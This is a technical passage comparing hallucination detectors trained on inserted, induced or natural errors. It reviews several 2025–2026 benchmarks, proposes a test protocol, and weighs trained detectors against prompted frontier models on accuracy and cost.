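Most of the detectors described so far learned from inserted errors, but in use they have to find errors that models make by themselves, and the skill may not carry over. An inserted error is usually a small edit to clean text, while a model that misinterprets its source may write several sentences based on the mistake. The model that inserts the errors also tends to use certain wording, and the designers choose which types of error it makes. A detector could learn any of these patterns, score well on a test set made the same way, and still miss natural errors.

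In 2021, Tanya Goyal and Greg Durrett compared the errors that summarisation models made with simple errors inserted by fixed rules, such as the swapped names and numbers used to train FactCC. The two kinds differed greatly on XSum, a collection of one-sentence news summaries. Training on a small set of natural errors marked by people also worked better there than training on the inserted ones. Language models can now insert far more varied errors, so the 2021 result may not apply to newer detectors.

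### Natural, induced and inserted errors

*Induced* errors fall between natural and inserted errors. A model makes them itself, but under conditions that researchers set up to make errors likely. Belikova and Rykov call them semi-natural.

| Kind | How the error arises | Museum example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | A model makes it during its ordinary task | The model reads the source and still writes "65,000" |
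| Induced | A model makes it under conditions that invite errors | The model has to give the visitor count without the source, and guesses 80,000 |
| Inserted | Someone changes a correct answer on purpose | A program replaces "56,000" with "65,000" |

Several detectors are trained on PsiloQA, a dataset of induced errors in 14 languages. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues had GPT-4o write a question and a correct answer from a Wikipedia passage. Another model then answered the question without the passage, and GPT-4o marked whatever disagreed with the passage. For example, one passage gives 1987 as the year Japan Airlines became fully private, but the model answered 1989. A final filter removed refusals and subjective or incomplete questions. The whole dataset of more than 66,000 answers cost about $535, and its labels agreed with human labels about 80% of the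 time.

Induced errors lack the traces that a model leaves when it inserts errors into an answer. However, PsiloQA covers only errors that models make when guessing without evidence. A model that has the passage in its prompt makes other mistakes, such as reading the wrong row of a table or joining two facts that don't belong together.

Published descriptions of a dataset can disagree about whether its errors are synthetic or natural. Belikova and Rykov list FAVA's benchmark as synthetic, while *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses FAVA data as natural errors. The two are easy to confuse because FAVA's team inserted errors to make its training data and also had students mark errors in answers that models had written.

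### Peer reviews

FAVA is early evidence that training on inserted errors can work. Its training errors were all inserted, yet its edits added 3 to 9 points to the factual scores of biographies written by other models. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *HalluPeer*, using reviews of research papers, with the paper as the source and the review as the answer. They had Qwen3-32B insert errors into reviews from the machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, then trained detectors on the results, including one based on Qwen3-32B itself.

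To find out whether this detector had only learned patterns specific to Qwen's errors, the team made new test sets using two other models to insert errors. F1 for whole reviews changed little, falling by 1.2 to 2.0 points with Mistral Small 3.1 and rising by 0.1 to 1.9 points with Llama 3.3 70B. In the financial test K-FinHallu, by contrast, two strong detectors caught far fewer of Gemini's unsupported additions than of GPT-4o's. The difference may arise because all of Lin and colleagues' inserting models worked from the same list of error types, with a detailed instruction for each. The experiment therefore tests the detector on new wording, but hardly on new kinds of error.

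The team also tested on real errors. Two experts compared 1,161 NeurIPS reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 that contained a hallucinated claim. The trained detectors had learned only from errors inserted into ICLR reviews.

| Detector | Errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 20 | 252 | 7% |
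| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The trained Qwen3-32B found every error, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. It flagged 272 of the 1,161 reviews, and about one in 14 of those contained a real error. If each check takes ten minutes, checking the flagged reviews would take 45 hours, or more than two hours per error. Checking all the reviews would take about 194 hours, so the detector saves roughly three quarters of the work. Because most of its flags are false, it could not be left to act on its own.

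This precision is low mostly because errors are rare. When half of the NeurIPS reviews contained an inserted error, the same detector had a precision of 87% and a recall of 85%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean reviews. With only 20 errors in 1,161 reviews, only about one in eight flags from a detector with that false-positive rate would be correct.

The rest of the loss comes from false positives, which rose from about 13% to 22%. The clean reviews in the inserted test may have been unusually easy. To avoid starting from unreliable text, Lin and colleagues had used only reviews whose main points matched the meta-review, a summary of the reviews that informs the conference's decision. This left ordinary, messier reviews out of both training and testing. They also found that the detector flags reviewers who accurately repeat an exaggerated claim from the paper.

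The perfect recall is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because Qwen3-32B found 19 of the 20 errors without training. After training, it found one more error and raised 85 fewer false alarms. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved more, finding two more errors and raising 124 fewer false alarms. Because there were only 20 errors, finding all of them is also consistent with a true recall as low as 83%.

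These errors are also natural in a slightly different sense, since people rather than models made them. One reviewer asked why a paper had set a threshold at 0.5, when the paper gives 0.2. Another confused "maximax" with "minimax" and accused the paper of contradicting itself. These mistakes closely resemble inserted errors. Both examples come from a separate check of 200 of the detector's flags, of which 11 were right. They may therefore be the kind of error that the detector finds most easily, and a model's errors could be harder to detect.

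### Image captions

The best comparison for errors that a model made by itself comes from image captions. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write long captions for 1,000 images, including film stills, charts and screenshots. Annotators corrected the mistakes with as few other changes as possible, and a program compared the two versions to locate the model's errors.

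Gemini 3 Flash then inserted new errors into the corrected captions. GPT-5.2 tried to find these errors without seeing the images, and the team removed the ones it found. After two rounds, the remaining errors should have been hard to detect from the wording alone. The filtering did make a difference, lowering GPT-5.2's own F1 with the images from 0.63 to 0.43. Even so, the inserted errors were far easier than the natural ones:

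| Model | F1 on inserted errors | F1 on natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The scores are for individual tokens. Gemini 3 Pro was at a disadvantage on the natural errors because it had made them itself, but the scores of GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 dropped just as steeply. The mix of error types doesn't explain the gap either. Gemini 3 Pro marked 63% of the inserted text that misstated where things were, but only 9% of the natural text with that error. Where the text misread writing in the image, it marked 88% of the inserted text and 40% of the natural text.

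The scoring may explain a little of the difference. About 37% of the original captions had no errors, and if the average counts each of those as zero, no model could score above 0.63 on the natural set. Correcting for this would raise Gemini 3 Pro's score only from 0.10 to about 0.16.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that an inserted error is a local change, whereas a natural one is tied to how the model wrote the whole caption. In one of their examples, a caption of a Mac screenshot mentioned the Safari icon in the row of apps at the bottom of the screen. The icon is normally there, but not in this image, and most of the models missed the mistake. The caption model probably described what such screenshots usually show, and a detector that had learned the same pattern would tend to miss the error. The same could happen with documents if a model adds a common contract term that the contract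 in question leaves out.

The team only prompted these models, so training on the wrong errors can't explain their low scores. The experiment shows that a detector's score on inserted errors can be several times higher than its score on natural ones. Captions are harder to check than most documents because the detector also has to interpret the image correctly, and the gap for text could be smaller.

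The models' ranking changed much less than their scores. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.86 between the F1 scores on inserted and natural errors. Qiu and colleagues found something similar with 14 language models on English text, where accuracy on their inserted errors had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy on natural ones. For agent trajectories, which are records of a model's steps and tool calls, the correlation was 0.69 for F1 but only 0.17 for accuracy, which is too low to distinguish from chance.

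Tests with inserted errors can therefore help a team choose among general models for checking text. They are less reliable for comparing a general model with a detector trained on inserted errors, because the detector has an advantage that it may lose on natural errors.

### Harder errors or vaguer labels

A low score on natural errors can also come from the labels. The Qwen3.5-2B detector built by Kovács and colleagues is a good case, because they tested it on all three kinds of error:

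| Test data | Kind of error | Span F1 | Whole-answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| README files | Inserted | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Wikipedia | Inserted | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Research papers | Inserted | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Tool output | Inserted | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Code | Inserted | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| PsiloQA | Induced | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 0.57 | 0.82 |

RAGTruth was part of the training data, so the 0.57 doesn't measure transfer from inserted to natural errors. The detector did worst on natural errors even though it was trained on examples of them.

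Part of the reason is that human annotators choose less predictable boundaries than a program does. Mu-SHROOM's annotators averaged a character F1 of only 0.65 against the majority of their colleagues. If RAGTruth's annotators varied as much, a span F1 of 0.57 would be close to the best any detector could reach.

The whole-answer score, which doesn't depend on boundaries, also falls, from 0.97 on Wikipedia to 0.82 on RAGTruth. RAGTruth's lower share of hallucinated answers (35%, compared with about half) would account for only about one point of this drop. The rest could come from subtler errors or from the many errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed. Comparing these two datasets can't separate the two explanations, but a test on relabelled answers, such as those in RAGTruth++, would help separate them.

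Inserted errors can be hard to detect, as the low score on code shows. For code, the sources are long, the answers contain a lot of new text, and many errors depend on what the user asked for. A detector's score can differ as much between two subjects as between inserted and natural errors, so a fair comparison of the two kinds of error has to keep the subject the same.

### Training that does not carry over

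Qiu and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on errors inserted into Chinese text, English text and English agent trajectories, with 5,000 examples of each. On new examples from the same benchmark, HaluCheck, the models improved at detecting, locating and correcting errors. When tested on other teams' test sets, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent tasks.

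This failure may not be specific to natural errors, because one of the outside test sets, HaluEval, also contains hallucinations deliberately generated with a model. So models trained on one team's artificial errors may fail to detect even another team's. HaluCheck's text examples also come without a source, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training, which makes them weaker evidence about detectors that compare an answer with documents. The agent examples are closer to that task because the trajectory contains the evidence.

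Training on natural errors doesn't guarantee transfer either. Ridder and colleagues compared detectors on three sets of answers to questions, none of which contains inserted errors. The scores give the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated token above a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing:

| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect (large) | 95.6% (trained on it) | 61.0% | 69.0% |
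| HDM-2 | 90.6% (trained on it) | 68.7% | 75.0% (trained on it) |
| HallucinationProbes | 70.1% | 70.0% | 76.4% |
| RAGognizer | 90.3% | 93.3% (trained on it) | 77.0% |

LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth, where people marked natural errors. It is excellent on more data of the same kind, but only slightly better than guessing on RAGognize. RAGognize differs from RAGTruth in several ways at once. It uses facts from after May 2024, which the answering models could not have learned in training. Half of its prompts leave out the passage with the answer, so many of its errors are induced. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the errors, and its labels for 100 whole answers closely matched one person's (an F1 of 95.4%), but nobody checked where it marked the start and end of each error.

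RAGognizer, Ridder and colleagues' detector, did much better in the other direction, reaching 90.3% on RAGTruth without training on it, though only 77.0% on HDM-Bench. It also scored 90.4% for whole answers on HaluEval, so it could recognise many inserted errors despite never having trained on them. RAGognizer reads the activations of a model with 4 billion parameters, about ten times the size of LettuceDetect, and this difference in size may matter as much as the training data.

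PsiloQA's results depend just as much on the test. Rykov and colleagues trained the same small encoder, mmBERT, on either PsiloQA or RAGTruth's questions. The PsiloQA version's average precision, which combines precision across all thresholds, was 45% higher on the English part of Mu-SHROOM. Here induced errors made better training data than natural ones, at one seventeenth of the cost. But PsiloQA is also many times larger than the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which has 5,034 training answers. Mu-SHROOM also resembles PsiloQA in testing for factual errors instead of faithfulness to a supplied source. In Huang and Lane's tests, a detector trained on PsiloQA did very badly on RAGTruth's own questions, where the answering model did have documents.

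These results suggest that whether the training errors occurred naturally matters less than how closely they resemble the errors of the system in use. If a company's assistant always receives the right contract, the training data needs examples of misreadings. If the search program often returns the wrong contract instead, induced errors may be closer to the ones the assistant will make.

### A test protocol

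To find out why a detector fails, a team can start with test examples made exactly like the training data, and then change one condition at a time:

| Test set | What changes | What a large drop suggests | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inserting model | Another model inserts the errors, with newly written instructions | The detector learned one model's habits or one prompt's idea of an error | Use several inserting models and prompts in training |
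| New domain | Sources and answers come from a subject absent from training | The detector depends on familiar vocabulary or document formats | Add sources from the new subject |
| Natural errors | The errors come from the system that the detector will check | The inserted errors are too easy or of the wrong types | Add natural or induced errors to training |
| Clean answers | Unaltered answers from the same system contain no errors | The training answers were too tidy | Add clean answers from real use |

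It is important to write new instructions for the first test because HalluPeer changed the model but not the list of error types. For the natural errors, the team can correct each one and then insert a new error into the corrected text, as DetailVerifyBench does. The versions with natural and inserted errors then have the same source and nearly the same wording, so a difference in recall must come mainly from the errors themselves.

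People have to look for natural errors without seeing the detector's flags. If they check only what the detector flagged, they can measure its precision but will never find the errors it missed. When errors are rare, random sampling requires a lot of labeling: if 5% of answers contain hallucinated claims, a team has to label about 2,000 random answers to find 100 with errors. At the $3.50 per answer that Mishra and colleagues paid, one round of labels would cost about $7,000. If the detector catches 80 of those 100, its true recall is probably between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough for most decisions.

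About 1,900 of the same 2,000 answers are clean, so the team can measure the false-positive rate without further labelling, and with a smaller margin of error than for recall. It is best to report both rates separately for each test set. While developing the detector, the team can use induced errors instead, which take less work to collect, for example by removing the key passage from some of its own system's prompts. It should keep the natural errors out of training and tuning until the final test, and must replace any that later go into the training data with newly labelled ones.

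## Comparing trained detectors with frontier models

A team can prompt a frontier model to detect hallucinations instead of training a detector. On yes-or-no verdicts, small trained detectors and frontier models of the same period have mostly scored close together. Trained detectors lead by much more when the task is to name the type of error or mark its exact position, partly because they have learned how the makers of the test set label errors.

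### Yes-or-no verdicts

The general models in this table were given a prompt but not trained for the task. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Date | Trained detector | General model | Test data | Measure | Trained | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Phi-4 (FRED) | o3 | Financial answers, inserted errors | F1 | 97.5 | 90.3 |
| July 2025 | Phi-4 (FRED) | o3 | FAVA's texts, inserted errors | F1 | 92.1 | 89.7 |
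| October 2025 | HalluGuard | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLM-AggreFact | Balanced accuracy | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| October 2025 | InterpDetect | GPT-5 | Financial answers by GPT-4.1 mini, natural errors | F1 | 75.4 | 76.9 |
| December 2025 | FaithLens | GPT-5.2 | LLM-AggreFact and HoVer, cleaned labels | Macro F1 | 86.4 | 86.1 |
| May 2026 | Mistral 7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HaluEval, errors made on request | F1 | 99.6 | 82.5 |
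| May 2026 | Mistral 7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RAGTruth questions, natural errors | F1 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| May 2026 | Mistral 7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | TRIVIA+, natural errors | F1 | 66.3 | 69.4 |
| July 2026 | Qwen3.5-2B | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Code, inserted errors | F1 | 83.5 | 70.0 |

The three rows from May 2026 are the most informative, because Chen and colleagues compared the same two models on three tests. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on each test's own training data and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a carefully written prompt. The tuned Mistral recognised HaluEval's deliberately generated errors almost perfectly and beat Claude by 17 points. It led by only 5 points on RAGTruth's questions and was 3 points behind on TRIVIA+.

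Source length also affected the scores. On TRIVIA+ answers with sources under 1,000 characters, Mistral scored 0.73 and Claude 0.71. With sources over 5,000 characters, Mistral fell to 0.50 and Claude only to 0.62. Both models were old by the time of the study, so these results are a poor guide to choosing between current models.

InterpDetect comes from Pegasi AI, the startup that also made FRED. Tan and colleagues tested their trained classifier on answers that models had written to financial questions, with no inserted errors, and GPT-5 outperformed it. GPT-5's lead was small on answers by GPT-4.1 mini and large on answers by the very small Qwen3-0.6B (84.4 against 74.7). On GPT-4.1 mini's answers, the classifier missed few hallucinations but raised many false alarms, while GPT-5 caught only 66% of the hallucinated answers, with a precision of 92%. Other detectors and language models supplied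 the labels, so a difference of a point or two means little.

FaithLens, with 8 billion parameters, is the strongest case for a small trained detector. Si and colleagues report that its average across 12 datasets is slightly higher than GPT-5.2's and clearly higher than those of GPT-4.1 (83.0), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (82.6) and o3 (82.1). But GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the datasets and FaithLens on only four, with one tie. FaithLens owes its higher average mainly to summaries of meetings, where it scored 87.2 against GPT-5.2's 79.8, and to one-sentence news summaries. On RAGTruth, the dataset closest to the answers a RAG system gives, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 and FaithLens 86.8. Overall, the result is closer to a tie than a win for FaithLens, which is still impressive for such a small model.

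HalluGuard, with 4 billion parameters, also roughly tied with GPT-4o (75.7 against 75.9). In Bergeron and colleagues' table of LLM-AggreFact scores, all but one of the models with at least 4 billion parameters scored between 73 and 78, including one with 405 billion. The labels may be limiting the scores, since a model a hundred times larger does no better. Seo and colleagues found many wrong or ambiguous labels in these datasets, which makes this explanation more likely.

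A prompted Claude Opus 4.7 missed a few of the natural errors in *HalluPeer*'s peer reviews that the trained Qwen3-32B found, but it raised far fewer false alarms.

### What FRED's comparison measured

FRED's lead over o3 is larger than most of these. The percentages that Tan and colleagues published for financial answers fit a test set with 183 hallucinated passages, of which Phi-4 would have caught 177 with 3 false alarms, and o3 173 with 27. Most of the gap therefore comes from o3 flagging clean passages.

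The prompt for o3 was likely to cause false alarms. It opens with a reference to "a passage with factual errors", although later instructions cover what to return if there are none. Its only worked example is also flawed because the "edited" version ends with an unverifiable sentence that isn't in the passage being checked. The example therefore shows a model adding an error instead of finding one. The last line is a request for a "paragraph with inserted errors".

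Phi-4 was trained on about 34,000 examples made by the same process as the test. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only on synthetic errors. The result is good evidence that training teaches a model to recognise errors of a known kind, but it doesn't show that Phi-4 would beat o3 on the mistakes a financial assistant actually makes.

Training a detector also didn't guarantee that it would beat o3. The tuned Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 88.3 on the same verdicts, two points below o3, while the tuned Qwen3-14B scored 91.1, barely above o3.

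### Naming the type of error

Tan and colleagues' headline result is a "30% gain in overall detection performance" over o3. The gain is relative, from an overall F1 of 71.9 to 93.8. These are the scores on financial answers behind it:

| | Phi-4 F1 | o3 F1 | o3 precision | o3 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 86.0 | 52.2 | 37.2 | 87.1 |
| Temporal | 93.3 | 83.8 | 89.9 | 78.5 |
| Entity | 92.1 | 63.8 | 66.7 | 61.1 |
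| Relation | 88.1 | 46.6 | 39.5 | 56.7 |
| Contradictory | 94.3 | 29.4 | 66.7 | 18.9 |
| Unverifiable | 94.5 | 78.9 | 93.8 | 68.2 |
| Average of the six types | 91.4 | 59.1 | | |
| "Overall" | 93.8 | 71.9 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| Any error (yes or no) | 97.5 | 90.3 | 86.5 | 94.5 |

The paper doesn't define "overall". It isn't the average of the six types, which is lower for both models. It also can't come from pooling the six types alone. GPT-4.1 mini, the weakest model in the comparison, has an overall recall of 58.4%, although its recall is above 54% for only one type.

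The published figures fit an "overall" score that pools the six types with the yes-or-no verdict. If the test set has the same mix of types as the training data, and verdicts make up about 38% of the total, pooling gives the overall recall of all eight models to within a point. The overall score would then understate the gap on types, because it would include the verdicts, on which o3 did well. The gap is 32 points when averaged across the six types, 22 on the overall score and 7 on the verdicts.

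On FAVA's texts, Phi-4 scored higher than o3 both overall (79.8 against 69.8) and on average across the six error types (78.1 against 62.4). But o3 was better at entity errors (67.2 against 54.9).

Trained detectors lead by more on error types than on verdicts, probably mainly because types depend on conventions. A trained model learns these from thousands of examples, while a prompted model has to guess them from a short definition. A verdict also has only two possible values, so a model can get it right even if, for instance, it flags a passage because of one error and misses two others. And when a prompted model already scores 90 on verdicts, a trained model has less room to improve on that score.

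FRED's example of a contradictory statement is "The company was profitable in Q4 2022", where the source reports a loss. Suppose o3 changes "profitable" to "unprofitable" and tags the change as a relation error. The correction is right, and the label is reasonable, since the prompt describes relation errors as a few words that are often the opposite of what they should be. The scoring would still count this as both a missed contradictory statement and a false relation error.

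o3's results look much like this. It missed four out of five contradictory statements by type, yet it caught 94.5% of the hallucinated passages. It also found 87% of the numerical errors while using that label far too often, which is what would happen if it tagged the wrong figure inside a statement that the test set calls contradictory. The prompt makes this more likely, because its definition of a numerical error includes failing to consider time periods, which overlaps with the temporal type. o3's corrections of the same answers were also about as good as Phi-4's or better, and it couldn't have corrected errors that it hadn't found.

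It is unknown how much of the 32-point lead comes from conventions. Tan and colleagues could find out by giving o3 a few dozen labelled examples, or by rescoring both models with the six types merged into contradictions and unsupported additions. A team whose software needs exactly these six labels may not care why the lead exists, since it can use a model that follows their conventions. But much of the lead could disappear for a team that only needs to know whether to replace or delete a claim.

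The earliest of these comparisons with general models, from January 2024, tested FAVA, and its result is now mainly of historical interest. Mishra and colleagues judged each sentence separately for each of six error types and averaged the six F1 scores. FAVA beat ChatGPT by 23.7 points, with or without retrieved documents, and also beat GPT-4. The test used natural errors, so FAVA didn't gain its lead by training on errors made the same way. But the comparison with GPT-4 was unfair because FAVA had retrieved documents and GPT-4 didn't. The labels were also uncertain because human annotators often disagreed about the error types.

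### Marking the exact position

The largest gap of all is in code. Kovács and colleagues compared two large open models, Nemotron 3 Ultra and gpt-oss-120b, with their own trained detector, which has only 2 billion parameters:

| Detector on code answers | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 | Whole-answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, general prompt | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
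| Nemotron 3 Ultra, coding prompt | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-120b, coding prompt | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

Nemotron found about as much of the hallucinated code as the trained detector did, but it marked four to six times as much text as was wrong. Some of the excess could be a matter of convention, because the inserted errors are as short as possible, often a single function name, and the general prompt has no instruction to mark the shortest span. A judge that marks the whole line around an invented name has found the error but gets low precision.

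The judges also did poorly when scored on whole answers, where span boundaries don't matter. About half of the answers were hallucinated, so a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.67. The judges scored between 0.66 and 0.70, so they could hardly tell clean answers from hallucinated ones, partly because they flagged correct new code. In a small additional test, a reasoning judge treated code missing from a shortened source as evidence that a function was invented. It also failed to copy some spans exactly, so a program couldn't find them in the answer.

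The gap was much smaller for ordinary documents. With the general prompt, gpt-oss-120b had a span F1 of 0.60 on research papers, compared with 0.75 for the trained detector, 0.67 compared with 0.87 on README files, and 0.66 compared with 0.82 on Wikipedia pages. On research papers, it did slightly better than the trained mmBERT classifier (0.58). On the output of software tools, it was far behind the trained detector again, with 0.33 compared with 0.72.

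These are strong reasons to train a detector for code, or at least to test a judge carefully before using it on code. But both judges are open models, and the comparison includes none of the strongest closed models of 2026. The test errors also came from the same process as most of the training errors, as in FRED.

### What prompted models miss

Peisakhovsky and colleagues studied general models on their own in September 2025, using the FINAL benchmark of news summaries. The models had to describe every error in a summary, and these are their F1 scores:

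| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Instructions and examples | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Splitting the summary into atomic facts | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| The model's own yes-or-no verdict first | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
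| A trained checker's verdict first | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The correct verdict first | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude the most, raising its recall from 26% with instructions only to 67%. This took Claude from the worst of the four models to the best, so a study that used only the first prompt would have underestimated it.

In the bottom three rows, the system first decides whether the summary contains any error, and the model lists errors only if the answer is yes. The models answered yes too rarely in the first step, so they missed more errors than when they listed errors directly. TrueTeacher, an older checker with 11 billion parameters that was trained for such yes-or-no decisions, handled the first step better than any of the four models, but using it only matched the results of skipping that step.

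Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked a model to list the errors in a summary, and counted the summary as hallucinated if the model listed at least one. This gave a higher F1 for verdicts than asking only for a yes or no, so a team that needs just a verdict should still ask the judge to list the errors.

The errors that all four models missed most often were true details that the source did not contain. For example, one summary correctly named the asteroid Ryugu, although its source mentioned only "an asteroid".

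To find out whether the models missed such additions *because* they were true, the team had annotators replace them with similar false ones, such as a different British city for London. GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false versions. The sample contained only errors that GPT-4o had missed the first time, so it might have caught some of the original additions on a second try, but probably not enough to explain such a large change. The team also measured the probability GPT-4o assigned to each missed addition being correct, and for the true ones it was mostly close to 1.

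This weakness probably matters less for private documents, such as a company's contracts, because the model has no memory of them to compare a claim with. It matters more for news, medicine and law, where a frontier model has learned many of the relevant facts and the answering model may have learned the same ones. Tests with inserted errors tend to hide the problem because a model told to insert an unsupported statement usually makes up a false one, the kind judges catch.

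FINAL includes no trained detector that lists errors, so it doesn't show whether one would do better than frontier models. Training could help if the data contained many true claims that the source doesn't support, labeled "unsupported". Cho and colleagues produce such examples by keeping a correct answer and replacing its source.

Apart from flagged omissions, the most common false alarms occurred when a model failed to make a simple deduction from the source. Avoiding this error requires better reasoning, and newer models may make it less often.

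### The newest models tested

HaluCheck, from November 2026, is the most recent test in this section and includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Qiu and colleagues built it from two tasks, in English and Chinese. In the text task, a model has to find altered facts in a short passage without any source, so the scores mostly reflect what the model learned in training. In the agent task, it has to decide whether a step in an agent's record conflicts with the rest of the record.

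These are the English results for some of the 14 models, in percent:

| Model | Text: accuracy | Text: span F1 | Agent: accuracy | Agent: first wrong step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 73.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 60.1 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 42.9 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.5 | 25.3 | 70.6 | 70.4 |
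| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 25.4 | 66.6 | 65.3 |

The last column counts only hallucinated records that the model correctly flagged. Accuracy gives half a point for "uncertain", so a model that always answers "uncertain" scores 50%. These half points matter in the text task, where GPT-5 Mini answered "uncertain" for more than half of the passages and scored 65.3%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is 31 points ahead of Qwen3-8B in the text task but only 6 points ahead in the agent task. This may be because a model's own knowledge helps much less when the evidence is already in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues' experiments with web search fit this explanation, since search results helped the weaker models more than the stronger ones. Alternatively, the agent task may be hard for every model in a way that size doesn't fix. Errors in an agent's plan were harder to detect than misread results or faulty tool calls.

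On the Chinese agent records, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best accuracy, at 64.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro exactly 50%, the score a model would get by giving every record the same verdict. A manual check found that only 84% of the inserted errors in the Chinese records were valid, compared with 92% in the English ones, so some labels are wrong, but far too few to explain scores at the level of chance. The Chinese records also come partly from different kinds of agent than the English ones, so the language may not be the cause of the low scores.

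HaluCheck therefore gives no reason to trust a frontier model's verdict on a long agent record without testing the model first. It also isn't a good basis for choosing a frontier model, because accuracy on its agent task barely predicted accuracy on natural errors. It doesn't compare these models with a generally useful trained detector, because the gains of the team's fine-tuned models didn't carry over reliably to other tests.

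None of these scores should be assumed to hold for newer models. In InterpDetect's test on GPT-4.1 mini's answers, GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 55.9 and GPT-5 had 76.9. A trained detector with a score of 75 would have been far ahead of GPT-4.1 but slightly behind GPT-5. Papers also still cite old scores. Kovács and colleagues list GPT-4's whole-answer F1 of 63.4 on RAGTruth, published in 2024, next to their own detector's 81.8, and warn that the figures don't come from a single shared test.

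### Cost

Trained detectors have a clearer advantage in price. Si and colleagues measured the cost of checking 1,200 claims:

| Model | Cost | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | $0.10 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | $1.20 | 84.4 |
| o3 | $8.80 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | $11.40 | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $14.50 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.30 | 86.1 |
| o1 | $140.60 | 76.8 |

FaithLens was about 150 times cheaper than GPT-5.2 for nearly the same average score. Its cost estimate assumes a graphics processor that costs $0.80 an hour and is always busy, which implies that checking the 1,200 claims took about seven and a half minutes. A team that keeps the processor running all month pays about $576, however many claims it checks. GPT-5.2 costs 1.3 cents per claim, so FaithLens becomes cheaper at around 45,000 claims a month, or 1,500 a day. DeepSeek-V3.2 costs a tenth of a cent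 per claim, so FaithLens becomes cheaper than it only at about 19,000 claims a day. These thresholds count individual claims, so an answer with ten claims counts as ten.

These sums leave out the cost of labelling and of retraining when the answering model changes. Training can be cheap, as Tan and colleagues used a single rented processor with 40 GB of memory. The prices for the general models are from late 2025 and will have changed.

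A team can run a trained checker on every answer and a frontier model only on the flagged ones. If 10% of answers are flagged, the bill for the frontier model falls by about 90%. But errors that the checker misses never reach the frontier model. In FINAL, using TrueTeacher as a filter lowered average recall from 57% to 52%.

Some companies, such as banks, have to keep their documents on their own machines, so they can't send them to a hosted frontier model. Bergeron and colleagues designed HalluGuard for these companies. For them, the relevant comparison is between a trained detector and the best open model that their hardware can run.

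### A fair comparison

A comparison that avoids most of these problems would have the following features:

1. **Neutral test data.** The answers contain natural errors from the system that the detector will check, with labels from people. If inserted errors are included, a different process made them than the one behind the training data.
2. **The same evidence.** Both detectors read the same source text in full. If one has retrieved documents, so does the other.
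3. **A serious prompt.** The general model gets the annotators' labelling rules and several checked examples, some of them clean. The prompt doesn't suggest that an error is present. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues told GPT-4o that the summaries contained errors, which was true, its recall rose from 51% to 55% but its precision fell from 77% to 70%.
4. **Reasoning switched on, with the settings reported.** DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 84.4 with reasoning and 76.8 without it in Si and colleagues' test. That difference is larger than the lead of most trained detectors in the first table.
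5. **Equal tuning.** The team chooses the prompt and any threshold on the same development examples and then leaves them alone. Chen and colleagues set the tuned Mistral's threshold to the value with the highest F1, while Claude gave only yes-or-no answers and had no threshold to adjust.
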